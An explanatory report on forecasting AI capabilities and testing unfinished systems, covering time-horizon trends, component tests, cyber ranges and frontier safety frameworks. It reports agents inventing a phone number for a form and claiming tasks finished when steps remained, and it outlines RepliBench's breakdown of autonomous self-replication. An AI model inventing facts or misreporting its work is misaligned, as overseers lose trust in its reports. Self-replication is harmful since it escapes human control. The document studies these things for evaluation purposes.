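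Howe used 15 of the 30 runs to set a margin of error, which gave forecasts with a range of about 300 steps. The range contained the true time in all 15 other runs. A fixed guess would need a range of 1,750 steps to cover all 30 runs, so the alarm does provide information. The training loss could be used to rank the runs just as well, but its median warning was only 50 steps.

Howe then tested the unchanged rule on two new setups, and it was right for all 10 runs in one and 9 of 10 in the other. It gave no false alarms in the control runs, where induction could not develop because the text contained no repetition or the network had too few layers.

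Howe also looked for ways to make the rule fail, and found two. The first was an artificial language in which the early component was useful for its own sake. The component formed in all ten runs where induction was impossible, so every alarm in those runs was false. Requiring a slight improvement in copying at the same time removed the false alarms. The second was halving the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the weights. This more than doubled the gap between the alarm and the ability. Howe replaced the fixed gap with a ratio, in which induction appears at about 1.19 times the number of steps at which the alarm sounds. The ratio predicted all five runs in another new setup.

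The models in these forecasts had two layers and trained on artificial languages, and all the experiments needed only a single gaming graphics card. Howe also examined public models with up to a billion parameters and found that the early component came first in all three families. But each setup had only one run, so these results don't test forecasts of individual runs. Howe says the work doesn't show that the method applies to leading models.

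For most abilities that worry safety researchers, nobody knows of an early component to watch. A company that trains one very large model also can't train 30 copies to estimate the margin of error. Even where the method works, the developer has already paid for most of the training that leads to the ability by the time the warning comes. The warning could still be useful, because the developer can stop training or test the model before the ability appears.

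### Forecasts for agents

In 2025, Pimpale and colleagues made forecasts for agents and compared six forecasting methods. Some predict a model's score directly from its release date or training compute. The others first predict a measure of general ability, such as the main component that Ruan and colleagues used or a rating from head-to-head contests between models, and then convert it into a score.

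One forecast was that by early 2026 agents would solve 55% of SWE-bench Verified with low elicitation and 85% with high elicitation. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the best score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%, about 4 points below the high-elicitation forecast.

That figure is the best result anyone achieved, so it doesn't test the lower forecast. Later evidence suggests that the 30-point difference between the two forecasts was too large. In Liu and Han's tests with 2026 models, a harness of about 100 lines scored almost the same as Claude Code. But those models were newer, and elicitation can include more than the choice of harness.

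People have made similar forecasts without a formula. The AI Digest, a website about AI, asked 421 people to predict the best scores at the end of 2025. Most were fairly new to the field and expected rapid progress.

| Benchmark | Score when asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
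| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

On RE-Bench, a score of 1 represents the performance of human experts, and the result covers only five of the seven tasks. New results from OpenAI's o3 model raised the starting score for three of the benchmarks while the survey was open.

The median forecaster correctly expected large gains on all five benchmarks, but predicting whether agents would reach a particular score was harder. The median forecast wrongly implied that agents would not pass 75% of the Cybench tasks by the end of the year, and that they would pass 85% of SWE-bench Verified.

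The survey also covered the risk levels that OpenAI assigns to its models. The median forecast gave a 30% chance that the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high, and it did. A model could reach the high level either by inventing new threats or by giving enough help to people with only basic training. Many forecasters had argued that models would struggle to invent new threats, but they underestimated how soon a model would provide that much help. Predicting when a model will reach a threshold therefore requires considering every way it could do so, though a single outcome doesn't show that a 30% forecast was unreasonable.

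### How far does the time-horizon trend reach?

The most widely used forecasts for agents extend a trend published by METR. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the difficulty of a task is the time a human expert needs for it. METR fits a curve to each agent's results on tasks of different lengths. With time on a logarithmic scale, the curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)ᵝ)

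where t is how long the task takes a person and β is how sharply success falls on longer tasks. H is the 50% time horizon, because the agent succeeds half the time when t = H. If β = 1, the agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long.

METR (2026) found that the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about that update, put recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. The post forecast that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027.

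A forecast depends heavily on whether it uses the older or the more recent growth rate. If an agent's horizon is 12 hours, two years of doubling every seven months would raise it to about 130 hours, while doubling every four months would raise it to about 770. The two rates also lead to very different predicted dates for an agent that can do a month's work.

The starting point is uncertain too. METR measures an agent's time horizon, the task length at which it fails half the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66. To make this estimate, METR needs tasks that the agent often fails, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) reports that correcting one mistake in the fitting lowered the horizons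 of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones. METR's page warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had at the time.

In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, with results on longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information and reports that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. It also reports that time horizons, the length of tasks models can complete, double roughly every 3.6 months.

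If that report is right, the recent trend predicted Astra well. Astra came out about seven months after Opus 4.6. Over seven months, 12 hours grows to 40 if it doubles every four months, and to 24 if it doubles every seven. But the two measurements used different tasks, and a starting point of 5 or 66 hours would have given a very different prediction, so some of the agreement may be luck.

The new tasks also show how much the trend depends on the type of work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, models did worse on tasks that require judgement than on coding. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

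METR (2026) points out that the tasks it uses to measure horizons are self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months involve working with others. So we can't tell from an extrapolated horizon of three years whether an agent could do a three-year project that depends on colleagues.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that the forecasts already fail on real work. In data from inside OpenAI, the length of research tasks that AI completes with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolating METR's trend would predict. The comparison isn't exact, because employees may give a better model harder or vaguer tasks, which would hide some of its improvement. It is still good evidence against treating METR's horizon as the length of any job an agent can do.

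Unlike the methods based on loss, the trend predicts how the best available agent will perform on a certain date, with whatever models, harnesses and computing power developers have by then. A company can't use the trend alone to predict what a particular model will do before training it.

### Abilities nobody has listed

All of these methods begin with a task that someone has chosen. Ruan and colleagues' method requires scores on the task, Snell and colleagues' requires training examples, and Howe's requires a known early component. METR can measure only the tasks in its collection. If nobody thought to include a type of fraud or a way to disable a login page, none of these methods would flag it.

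Barak explains that even if we knew the exact loss of a future model, we might not know which tasks it could solve that a model trained with a tenth of the compute could not. This is because we often don't know how to divide a complex task into simpler, predictable parts until we have solved it.

There are some reasons to think new abilities will be at least partly related to old ones. Three numbers accounted for nearly all the variation in scores on the benchmarks that Ruan and colleagues used, so a new task that resembles those benchmarks will probably follow the same pattern. Havlík quotes a study by Lu and colleagues that attributes supposedly emergent abilities to a combination of memory, knowledge of language and learning from examples in the prompt. If so, a forecaster could look for tasks that combine known abilities. But the number of combinations is enormous, and benchmarks that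 leave out a kind of ability can't show whether it varies separately from the others.

Experienced forecasters can also predict abilities before they appear, with mixed success. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey and now works at METR, published predictions for 2026 that January. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she wrote that her forecasts for software engineering already seemed much too conservative. She had also predicted that AI systems wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal. After a run of new AI proofs, she decided that this prediction had failed too, but in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) she reports that this was harder to judge on closer inspection.

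## Can a capability be tested before the surrounding system is built?

Testers can run a trained model instead of forecasting its scores, but the system they need to judge may not exist yet. Suppose a company plans to sell an agent that fixes login faults without supervision, and it has the model but hasn't yet built the planner, search tool or test runner. Testers can measure each ability the agent will need, have a person do the planner's job, or run the model in a rough harness with a large budget and see how much of the task it completes.

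### What a component test can prove

Suppose that to repair a bug, an agent must find the faulty file and write a correct fix. If the model never writes a correct fix, the agent can't work unless something else writes it. A failed component test therefore counts against the system only if there is no other way to do that step. For example, a model that can't find the file by searching might find it from an error log or by asking the user. Passing both tests doesn't show that the agent works either, because the model may do each step separately but fail to combine them. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, apply the same logic to ways that AI could cause a catastrophe. Evidence for one step doesn't support the whole pathway, and blocking one step leaves other pathways to check.

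Overlooking a way to do a task can make the estimated upper limit on performance too low. Suppose searching finds the file in 20% of tasks and reading the error log finds it in 15%. At least one method works in 20% to 35% of tasks, depending on how much they overlap. A tester who considered only searching would set the limit at 20%, though it could be as high as 35%.

Similar arithmetic applies when the system needs both components. Suppose the model finds the file in 70 of 100 tasks and writes a correct fix in 60. It must succeed at both in at least 30 tasks, because 70 + 60 is 30 more than 100, and it can't succeed at both in more than 60. If the two success rates are a and b,

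max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(a, b)

Joint success is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%, only if the two are independent. It rises towards 60% if the model tends to succeed at both on the same tasks, and falls towards 30% if it tends to succeed at one where it fails at the other. With more components, the bounds quickly become too wide to be useful. If a system has ten components that each work 90% of the time, its success rate could be anywhere from 0% to 90%, and would be 35% if the components were independent.

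Results on office work suggest that an agent that passes one check on a task is more likely to pass the others. *EnterpriseOps-Gym* (Malay, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 1,150 tasks in simulated company software, such as attaching an article to a support case and emailing the customer. After each task, programs run an average of 5.3 checks on the final state of the databases, and the agent completes the task only if it passes all of them. Artificial Analysis' *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA* (2026) reports results for newer models. The best of them, Claude Fable 5, passed 79% of the checks and completed 51% of the tasks. If the checks were independent, we would expect it to complete about 0.79⁵·³, or 29%, of the tasks. Evidently, a run that goes wrong often fails several checks at once, though part of the difference arises because some tasks have fewer checks and are easier to pass in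 full.

The bounds assume that the model does each part as well in the system as in the test, which is often false. The exact formula is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

The last term is the chance of a correct fix after the model has found the file, with all the text from its search in the context. A component test usually gives the model the right file and nothing else. If the model writes a correct fix 60% of the time in that test, but only 35% of the time after a long search, joint success can't exceed 25% (0.7 × 0.35), which is below the lower bound of 30%. The same problem makes it unsafe to add up the effects of separate components. A tester can reduce it by testing B on the model's actual output from A.

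### Dividing a dangerous capability into parts

RepliBench (2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), used component tests to assess whether an agent could copy itself to other computers and keep running there without human help. It divided this ability into four areas: obtaining money and computing power, getting a copy of the model's weights, installing the copy elsewhere, and staying in operation. Each area had sets of smaller tasks. The models of the time could do many of these tasks but still had important gaps, and AISI concluded that they didn't yet pose a credible threat of replicating on their own.

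The conclusion holds only if the gaps are in components that the agent needs and can't get from someone else. A human accomplice could fill some of these gaps, so the claim is safest when limited to an agent acting alone. It also applies only to the models tested. If a newer model closes the last gap, the argument no longer holds, although passing every task still wouldn't prove the model could carry out the whole process.

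A list of components can also be incomplete. For office work, a tester might list searching for records, creating them and sending email. Malay and colleagues read through failed attempts and found several problems that such a list would miss. Agents created a record without first looking up the category it belonged to, ignored follow-up actions that company policy required, or said they had finished when steps remained. Measuring only how well agents carry out instructions also wouldn't show whether they decline tasks that can't be done. The benchmark includes 30 such tasks, for example ones that break a rule. The best model declined correctly, without changing anything it shouldn't, only 53.9% of the time.

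If the tester leaves out something the system needs, good results make the system look more capable than it is. Poor results make it look less capable when the missing component would have given it a second way of doing something.

### Milestones and measured help

If an agent fails at the third step of a long task, the test doesn't show whether it could have completed the fourth. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind dealt with this by dividing long tasks into milestones and measuring how much expert help an agent needed to reach each one. In one form of help, the model proposed several next actions and an expert chose the best.

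This help can be measured in bits of information. When the expert chooses one of eight proposals, the choice supplies at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits, so five such choices supply at most 15. If only one proposal in eight was right each time, a model choosing at random would make all five choices correctly once in 2¹⁵, or 32,768, attempts on average. A model that needs 15 bits is therefore far from finishing alone, while one that needs 3 bits may be close, since a harness that samples eight proposals and has a good verifier could replace the expert.

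The measure is not very informative if the expert does more than choose. An expert who writes out a command, or warns the agent about an upcoming problem, supplies information that is hard to count. An expert who already knows the solution may also choose the proposal that leads to it over another that would have worked.

Later benchmarks also use milestones. *ReplicatorBench* (2026), which is unrelated to RepliBench, tests whether agents can repeat published studies in the social and behavioural sciences. It divides 39 cases into three stages, with 3,128 checkpoints for partial credit, or about 80 per case. The checkpoints make it easier to see where an agent fails, but an agent that passes half of them isn't necessarily halfway to success, because the remaining half may contain all the difficult ones. Milestones also assume a particular route, so an agent that finds a shortcut may skip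 several and still complete the task.

### Letting a person play the missing part

Component substitution tests an unfinished system by having a person or an ideal tool do the work of the missing part. Malay and colleagues used it to estimate how much a better planner would help. They gave human-written plans to three weaker models and had each model carry them out in a plain agent loop. The table shows the share of tasks completed without and with these plans in the three areas that were hardest for models.

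| Model | Customer service | Human resources | IT services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 7% → 42% | 8% → 35% | 12% → 29% |
| Qwen3-30B | 5% → 34% | 8% → 33% | 7% → 21% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4% → 37% | 7% → 36% | 6% → 23% |

The gains range from 14 to 35 percentage points. Malay and colleagues conclude that planning, not tool use, is the main bottleneck, and that even small models can follow a good plan. Once it had a plan, the smallest model did about as well as the largest. But a good plan isn't enough, because every model still failed most of the tasks. In IT services, at least 70% of the tasks remained unsolved.

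The people who wrote the plans also had an advantage over any planner, because they had already carried out each task in the simulated software. Their plans explained every action with reference to the request, the company's policies and the available tools. In one of the benchmark's tasks, the agent has to find a customer's email address by searching linked records. Someone who has already done this knows which records to consult, but a planner that writes its plan before acting has to guess. The gain therefore reflects both better planning and knowledge of how the task turns out.

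A stand-in can also be worse than the real component. *LERa* (2025), a study of how robots revise their plans, used reference plans and near-perfect simulated robots to separate replanning from other sources of error. When nothing in the scene changed, the robots succeeded every time in two of the simulated environments but only about 75% of the time in the third, ALFRED. The reference plans for ALFRED didn't allow for objects hidden in containers, so a robot sent to fetch a knife might go to an empty drawer. A planner that adapted to what the robot found could have done better than the reference plan. For the same reason, the scores with human plans are only a rough upper limit on what a planner could achieve.

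If a system succeeds with a stand-in for a missing component, the rest of the system is good enough to work with a real component of the same quality. In *Learning When to Plan* (2025), a trained agent following human plans completed the survival game Crafter by mining a diamond, which none of the methods without human guidance achieved. It took about 20 attempts, so the agent had the necessary abilities but wasn't reliable.

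Testers can find out how much a result depends on an ideal stand-in by making the stand-in worse. Malay and colleagues normally gave agents exactly the tools each task needed, as if a perfect search system had selected them. They then added 5, 10 or 15 irrelevant tools that looked useful, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did no worse. A real search system would probably also leave out some of the right tools, which this test doesn't cover. The researchers could have checked the human plans in a similar way, by asking people who hadn't yet done the task to write them.

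### More help than a future system would give

Testers can also try to give a model more help than any likely future system would, by fine-tuning it, raising its token limit or allowing it many attempts. If the model still fails, a future system built on it will probably fail too.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured the effects of larger budgets and repeated attempts. In the main experiment, six models attempted tasks from five benchmarks in a plain harness that compacted long histories and allowed up to 999 answers per run. The table shows how much the average score rose when the budget was increased beyond the largest that published tests typically use.

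| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the experiment | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
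| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The HealthBench result is the best evidence of a real limit, because a budget about 600 times larger made almost no difference. The SWE-bench Pro result is weaker evidence, because the experiment less than doubled an already large budget. The FrontierMath figure is the least certain, because the experiment used only 12 problems.

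Failing a test is weak evidence that a model lacks a capability if its score is still rising when the token budget runs out. In a set of capture-the-flag exercises, where a model breaks into a system to retrieve hidden text, the scores of all ten models tested were still rising at 50 million tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while later ones generally kept improving. A budget that is more than enough for a current model may therefore be too small for the next one.

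High scores can also mislead. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any submitted answer was right, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. In half the runs, the harness also gave the model feedback on whether each answer was correct. With this feedback, repeated answers raised scores on Humanity's Last Exam by 25 points, compared with 9 points without it. The harness acted as a perfect verifier, which nobody would have when using the finished system on a new problem. The test is therefore also a component substitution, with the same weakness as the human plans.

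Snell and colleagues used fine-tuning to get above-chance scores from models that otherwise scored no better than chance. Fine-tuning is especially relevant when outsiders will be able to download the weights and fine-tune the model themselves, although enough of it amounts to making a new model.

Testers rarely have time to get the best performance from every model. Starace notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning harnesses for two of the models in its time-horizon study, and less on the others, and treats its published figures as reasonable lower limits. Several small shortfalls can add up to a large one. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) calculate that a test that falls 5% short in each of nine respects, such as the tools or the reasoning settings, captures only 0.95⁹, or 63%, of the possible performance. They acknowledge that this calculation assumes the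 shortfalls are independent, when they actually interact and can offset one another.

### Partial progress on a simulated attack

A model's partial progress on a long task can be an early sign of what a later model will do. AISI built a simulated company network, or range, called The Last Ones. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and never finished. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced about two months after releasing Opus 4.6, averaged 22 steps and took over the network in 3 of 10 runs.

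The averages understate the change. If three of the ten runs reached step 32 and the overall average was 22, the other seven averaged about 18 steps. So in most runs Mythos Preview got only slightly further than Opus 4.6 usually did, but it still solved a range that had previously been unsolved.

An average of 16 steps could also mean either that a single difficult step stops every run halfway or that every step is equally difficult. If a single step is the obstacle, the model will never finish until something gets it past that step. If the steps are equally difficult, the model succeeds at each one about 95% of the time and should finish about 22% of its runs. Opus 4.6 finished none of ten, which would happen about 8% of the time with equally difficult steps. This suggests that some steps were much harder than others, but ten runs are too few to be sure. Publishing the step at which each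 run stopped would be more informative than the average.

AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, focuses on operational technology, the systems that control industrial equipment. Mythos Preview failed to complete it, but AISI noted that the model got stuck in the sections on ordinary IT, so its failure is little evidence about its skill with operational technology. If experts had helped it past those sections, as in the milestone method, the range could have tested that skill directly.

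In later AISI tests, a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version saved later in development, completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 runs and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10. AISI concludes that large jumps in performance can happen without a new model release. A developer who tests one checkpoint therefore can't assume the result holds for the next.

Completing the range is good evidence for AISI's claim that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once someone has given it access. The ranges have no active defenders, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms, so the results don't show whether it could attack a well-defended network. They also don't show the most it could do on the range, because it was still making progress when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens.

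The earlier score was a useful but vague warning. It showed that a model could already do half of the steps, but not whether the rest would take two months or two years. Similarly, AISI measured how far models whose weights anyone can download trail the leading models, but cautions that this doesn't predict whether the downloadable models will repeat the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

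### One long trial in the real world

A range leaves out much of what a system would encounter in use. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding a small number of long, realistic trials to ordinary benchmarks. People may help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, and researchers read records of the agent's actions rather than rely on a single score.

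For their first trial, they asked an agent to write a simple iPhone app and publish it in the App Store. They used Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, an existing harness. They were more interested in the steps around the programming, such as signing the app, publishing a privacy policy and filling in Apple's forms. The agent built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later.

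People stepped in five times, four of them because of Apple's rules or a software crash. The fifth intervention was avoidable, because the agent had lost track of where to find login details it had already received. Kapoor and colleagues regard this as a memory problem rather than a lack of ability, since the agent found a way to continue after asking for help. A developer might be able to fix it with a better harness.

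The records also contained information that the outcome didn't show. The agent invented a phone number for Apple's form. While waiting for approval, it began, unprompted, to pass routine checks to sub-agents and keep shorter notes, which cut the running cost from $35 to $3 an hour. The trial cost about $1,000, but only $25 went on building and submitting the app. Almost all the rest went on checking whether Apple had replied, so a system designed for the job could be far cheaper than the trial suggests. Kapoor and colleagues told Apple about the result four weeks before publishing it, because agents might soon submit apps in large numbers.

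A single success shows that a task is possible but not that the agent is reliable, since an agent that succeeds only one time in five could also pass a single trial. The published app had a sound switch that did nothing, so Apple's approval was a weak test of quality. Because the reviewers raised no substantive objections, the trial also didn't show how the agent would respond to a rejection.

A failure would have been even harder to interpret, because the agent might have failed for a reason unrelated to its abilities. Letting people help reduces this problem but makes it less clear how much the agent did alone. Kapoor and colleagues therefore recommend stating in advance what a success would show, recording every intervention and publishing the records. They also advise a practice run. Theirs exposed several faults in the setup, even though they stopped before submission to avoid adding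 to Apple's queue.

### When someone builds the missing part

The best way to check an early test is to build the missing component and compare the results. Malay and colleagues did this for the planner, using Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| System | Customer service | Human resources | IT services |
|---|---|---|---|
| No separate plan | 16.7% | 21.6% | 17.6% |
| Plan written by a person | 55.7% | 56.5% | 33.3% |
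| Plan written by Sonnet 4.5 | 27.4% | 30.4% | 22.2% |
| Plan written by Sonnet 4.5, with a sub-agent for each part | 16.2% | 18.5% | 20.0% |

The test with human plans correctly predicted that planning would help in all three areas, but the real planner produced only 25% to 29% of the gain seen with human plans. A developer who used the human plans to forecast the success rate in customer service would have expected 56%, but the actual rate was 27%.

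Giving each part of the plan to a separate sub-agent removed about half of the benefit in IT services and all of it in the other two areas, where scores fell slightly below those without a plan. Malay and colleagues think this happened because each action depends on changes made by earlier ones. The human-plan test couldn't have revealed the problem, because in that test a single agent carried out the whole plan.

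A component's value can also change with the model. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) compared a single agent with a system that splits the work between a planner and an executor, using 729 tasks in business software. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the separate planner raised the success rate from 72.7% to 74.8% and the cost by 43%. With the stronger Claude Opus 4.6, the planner's benefit almost disappeared, apparently because the model did the planning itself. A developer who measured a planner's value with a weaker model could therefore spend months building one that adds little to the next model.

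Other work suggests that the early test correctly indicated how much room there was for improvement, though not necessarily where the improvement would come from. *StarHarness* (2026) describes an automatic method for improving harnesses. On 103 tasks from EnterpriseOps-Gym, it raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 23.3% to 43.7%, a gain within the range that human plans had produced for the weaker models. But the model and the selection of tasks differed from those in the early test, and the method could change more than the planning.

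Models' scores without human plans have also improved. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best overall score in Malay and colleagues' tests, at 37.4%. Four months later, Artificial Analysis reported 51% for Claude Fable 5, though in a different harness. Human resources and IT services were still the hardest areas, at 26% and 28%.

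## How do safety rules deal with systems that do not exist yet?

Developers release models before anyone has built most of the systems that will use them. Several AI companies have published frameworks to help decide when a release is safe. In a typical framework, the company names a dangerous capability, sets a threshold for it and promises certain safeguards if a model crosses that threshold.

Suppose the threshold is a score of T on some test. A model gets a score of s in the best harness available, the test may understate its true score by up to e, and later harnesses may add up to g. The model is sure to stay below the threshold only if

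s + e + g < T

The company can measure s and estimate e. But when it decides on the release, it has to guess g.

### OpenAI's framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. If a model reaches the High threshold in one of these areas, OpenAI must have safeguards before release. At the Critical threshold, it needs them during development too. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the most capable settings and the "best presently-available scaffolds" (harnesses). If OpenAI plans to release the weights, the testers should also fine-tune the model, as an attacker could.

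Because harnesses keep improving, OpenAI regards a single round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". A lower bound can show that a model has crossed a threshold, but it can't show that the model hasn't. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with Californian and EU law, repeats the point about lower bounds but adds that some tests can help rule out a dangerous capability. This makes sense if the test is much easier than the dangerous task. If a model can't exploit a known flaw even when told its location, it probably can't break into well-defended networks in any harness. A score just below the threshold is much weaker evidence that a model lacks the capability.

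Some thresholds already describe systems. One way to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity is for a "tool-augmented model" to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected computer systems without human help. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that GPT-6 Astra could do this "with the right tools and access". The capability belongs to the model and tools together, but OpenAI assigns the level to the model. That seems sensible for safety, because tools are easy to add later.

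OpenAI may treat a model as having crossed a threshold if it can't rule out that the model has done so, rather than setting a numerical margin for later improvement. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* explains that OpenAI did this with Astra in August 2026. A few weeks later, OpenAI concluded that the model had reached the Critical level. An internal group of OpenAI leaders makes such recommendations, and top management decides.

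OpenAI must also reassess an existing model if a significant change in how people can use it, such as fine-tuning or a major new feature, makes the earlier assessment out of date. The same applies when OpenAI builds an agent that substantially extends what AI can do, even for internal use. These are all changes OpenAI makes itself. For harnesses built elsewhere, it promises only to monitor new techniques and reassess its tests as needed.

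In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was revising the framework. But OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, still uses the High and Critical levels. OpenAI has also started to check models earlier. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue training any leading model with reinforcement learning, which rewards success. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model now also needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release.

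### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the EU Code

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, set a numerical safety margin. Anthropic aimed to design tests that would flag a model while it still needed about six times as much compute to become dangerous. It tested models after every fourfold increase in effective training compute, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. The 2024 version required testers to match what a realistic attacker could get from the model, with a margin for changes in the following months. Version 3, from February 2026, centres on Risk Reports, published every three to six months, in which Anthropic weighs capabilities, threats and safeguards together.

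Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets alert thresholds below its "critical capability levels", so a model should reach the alert threshold first and give the company time to respond before the next round of tests. If progress speeds up, the company can test more often or lower the threshold. The company's testers try to give the model the kind of harness people are likely to build around it.

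The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Of the four texts, it is the most specific about harnesses. Testers must be at least as skilled as the relevant attackers, and must give the model tools and harnesses at least as good as those it is likely to have in use. To judge which tools and harnesses are likely, they look at planned products and at known products built on similar models. The safety margin must allow for weak elicitation and for improvements after the test, but the Code doesn't specify how large the margin should be.

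To comply with the Code, OpenAI updates its report on a model if it has reason to believe its case for accepting the model's risks no longer holds. Further training, riskier uses in OpenAI's own products or a serious incident could all be reasons. Every six months, it also reviews whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It doesn't consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities "have not materially changed", if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code.

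Whether the first of these exceptions applies depends on what counts as a capability of the model. Suppose a customer's new harness doubles the number of attacks that an unchanged model can complete. The exception applies if capabilities are properties of the weights alone, since the weights are the same, but not if they include what the model can do with tools, as in OpenAI's own Critical threshold. The general duty to update would probably still cover the case, but only if OpenAI found out about the harness.

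The frameworks bind the companies that wrote them, not the customers who build on their models. OpenAI names one of its companies as responsible for compliance in the United States and another in the EU, but neither is responsible for everything a customer builds.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares twelve companies' frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. They measure written commitments rather than what companies do, and they predate version 3 of Anthropic's framework. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. A margin means little without that definition, because nobody can say what it is supposed to protect. The paper also points out that better harnesses can make new safeguards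 necessary even if the model stays the same.

Vague wording matters more now that the frameworks have legal force. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues say it is unclear what counts as a violation. It would be hard to prove, for example, that a company broke a promise to reassess its tests "as needed".

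### Models and systems in the EU AI Act

Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and that others can build into many kinds of system. Its developer must document it, give those who build on it the information they need, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the developer must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

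The duties for a system depend mainly on its purpose. The Act bans some uses. For high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, it requires risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. Repairing software is not normally a high-risk use. A company could therefore build a login-repair agent that can also break into websites, and that ability would create few duties under the Act.

A company that modifies someone else's model can become legally responsible for the modified version. European Commission guidelines suggest that this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Building a harness involves no training, so by this test its builder never becomes responsible for a new model, even if the harness greatly increases what the system can do.

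### Ten points below the threshold

Suppose a company sets its threshold at completing 50% of a set of simulated attacks, and its model completes 40%. The table shows what would happen if a later harness raised that score by as much as some harness changes did in 2026 studies.

| Harness change | Gain in points | New score |
|---|---|---|
| From one mature coding harness to another | 0.2 | 40% |
| A different way of planning, with the same tools (Gemini) | 11 | 51% |
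| Automatic improvement of a harness (GPT-5.4) | 20 | 60% |
| Retained reasoning and compaction (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 25 | 65% |
| The developer's own context features (Astra, max effort) | 36 | 76% |

A ten-point margin is enough in the first case and too small in the others. But these gains come from different tests, and they depend on the original harness. If the company tests its models with retained reasoning, the 40% already includes those 25 points. The company needs to know how much future harnesses will add to the score from its current best one, and none of these comparisons measures that directly.

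Random error in the test could be as large as the margin, even without a better harness. If the test consists of 100 independent tasks, a measured score of 40% is compatible with a true success rate of roughly 30% to 50%. To allow for ten points of error and a later gain of 11 points, the company would have to apply its safeguards to any model that scores 29% or more. To allow for the same error and a gain of 36 points, it would have to lower that cutoff to 4%, which might include almost every model it makes.

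The size of the margin also depends on how long it has to last. If the company runs the model on its own computers, it can test again in six months and add safeguards or withdraw the model. If it publishes the weights, it can't take them back, so the margin has to cover every harness anyone builds later.

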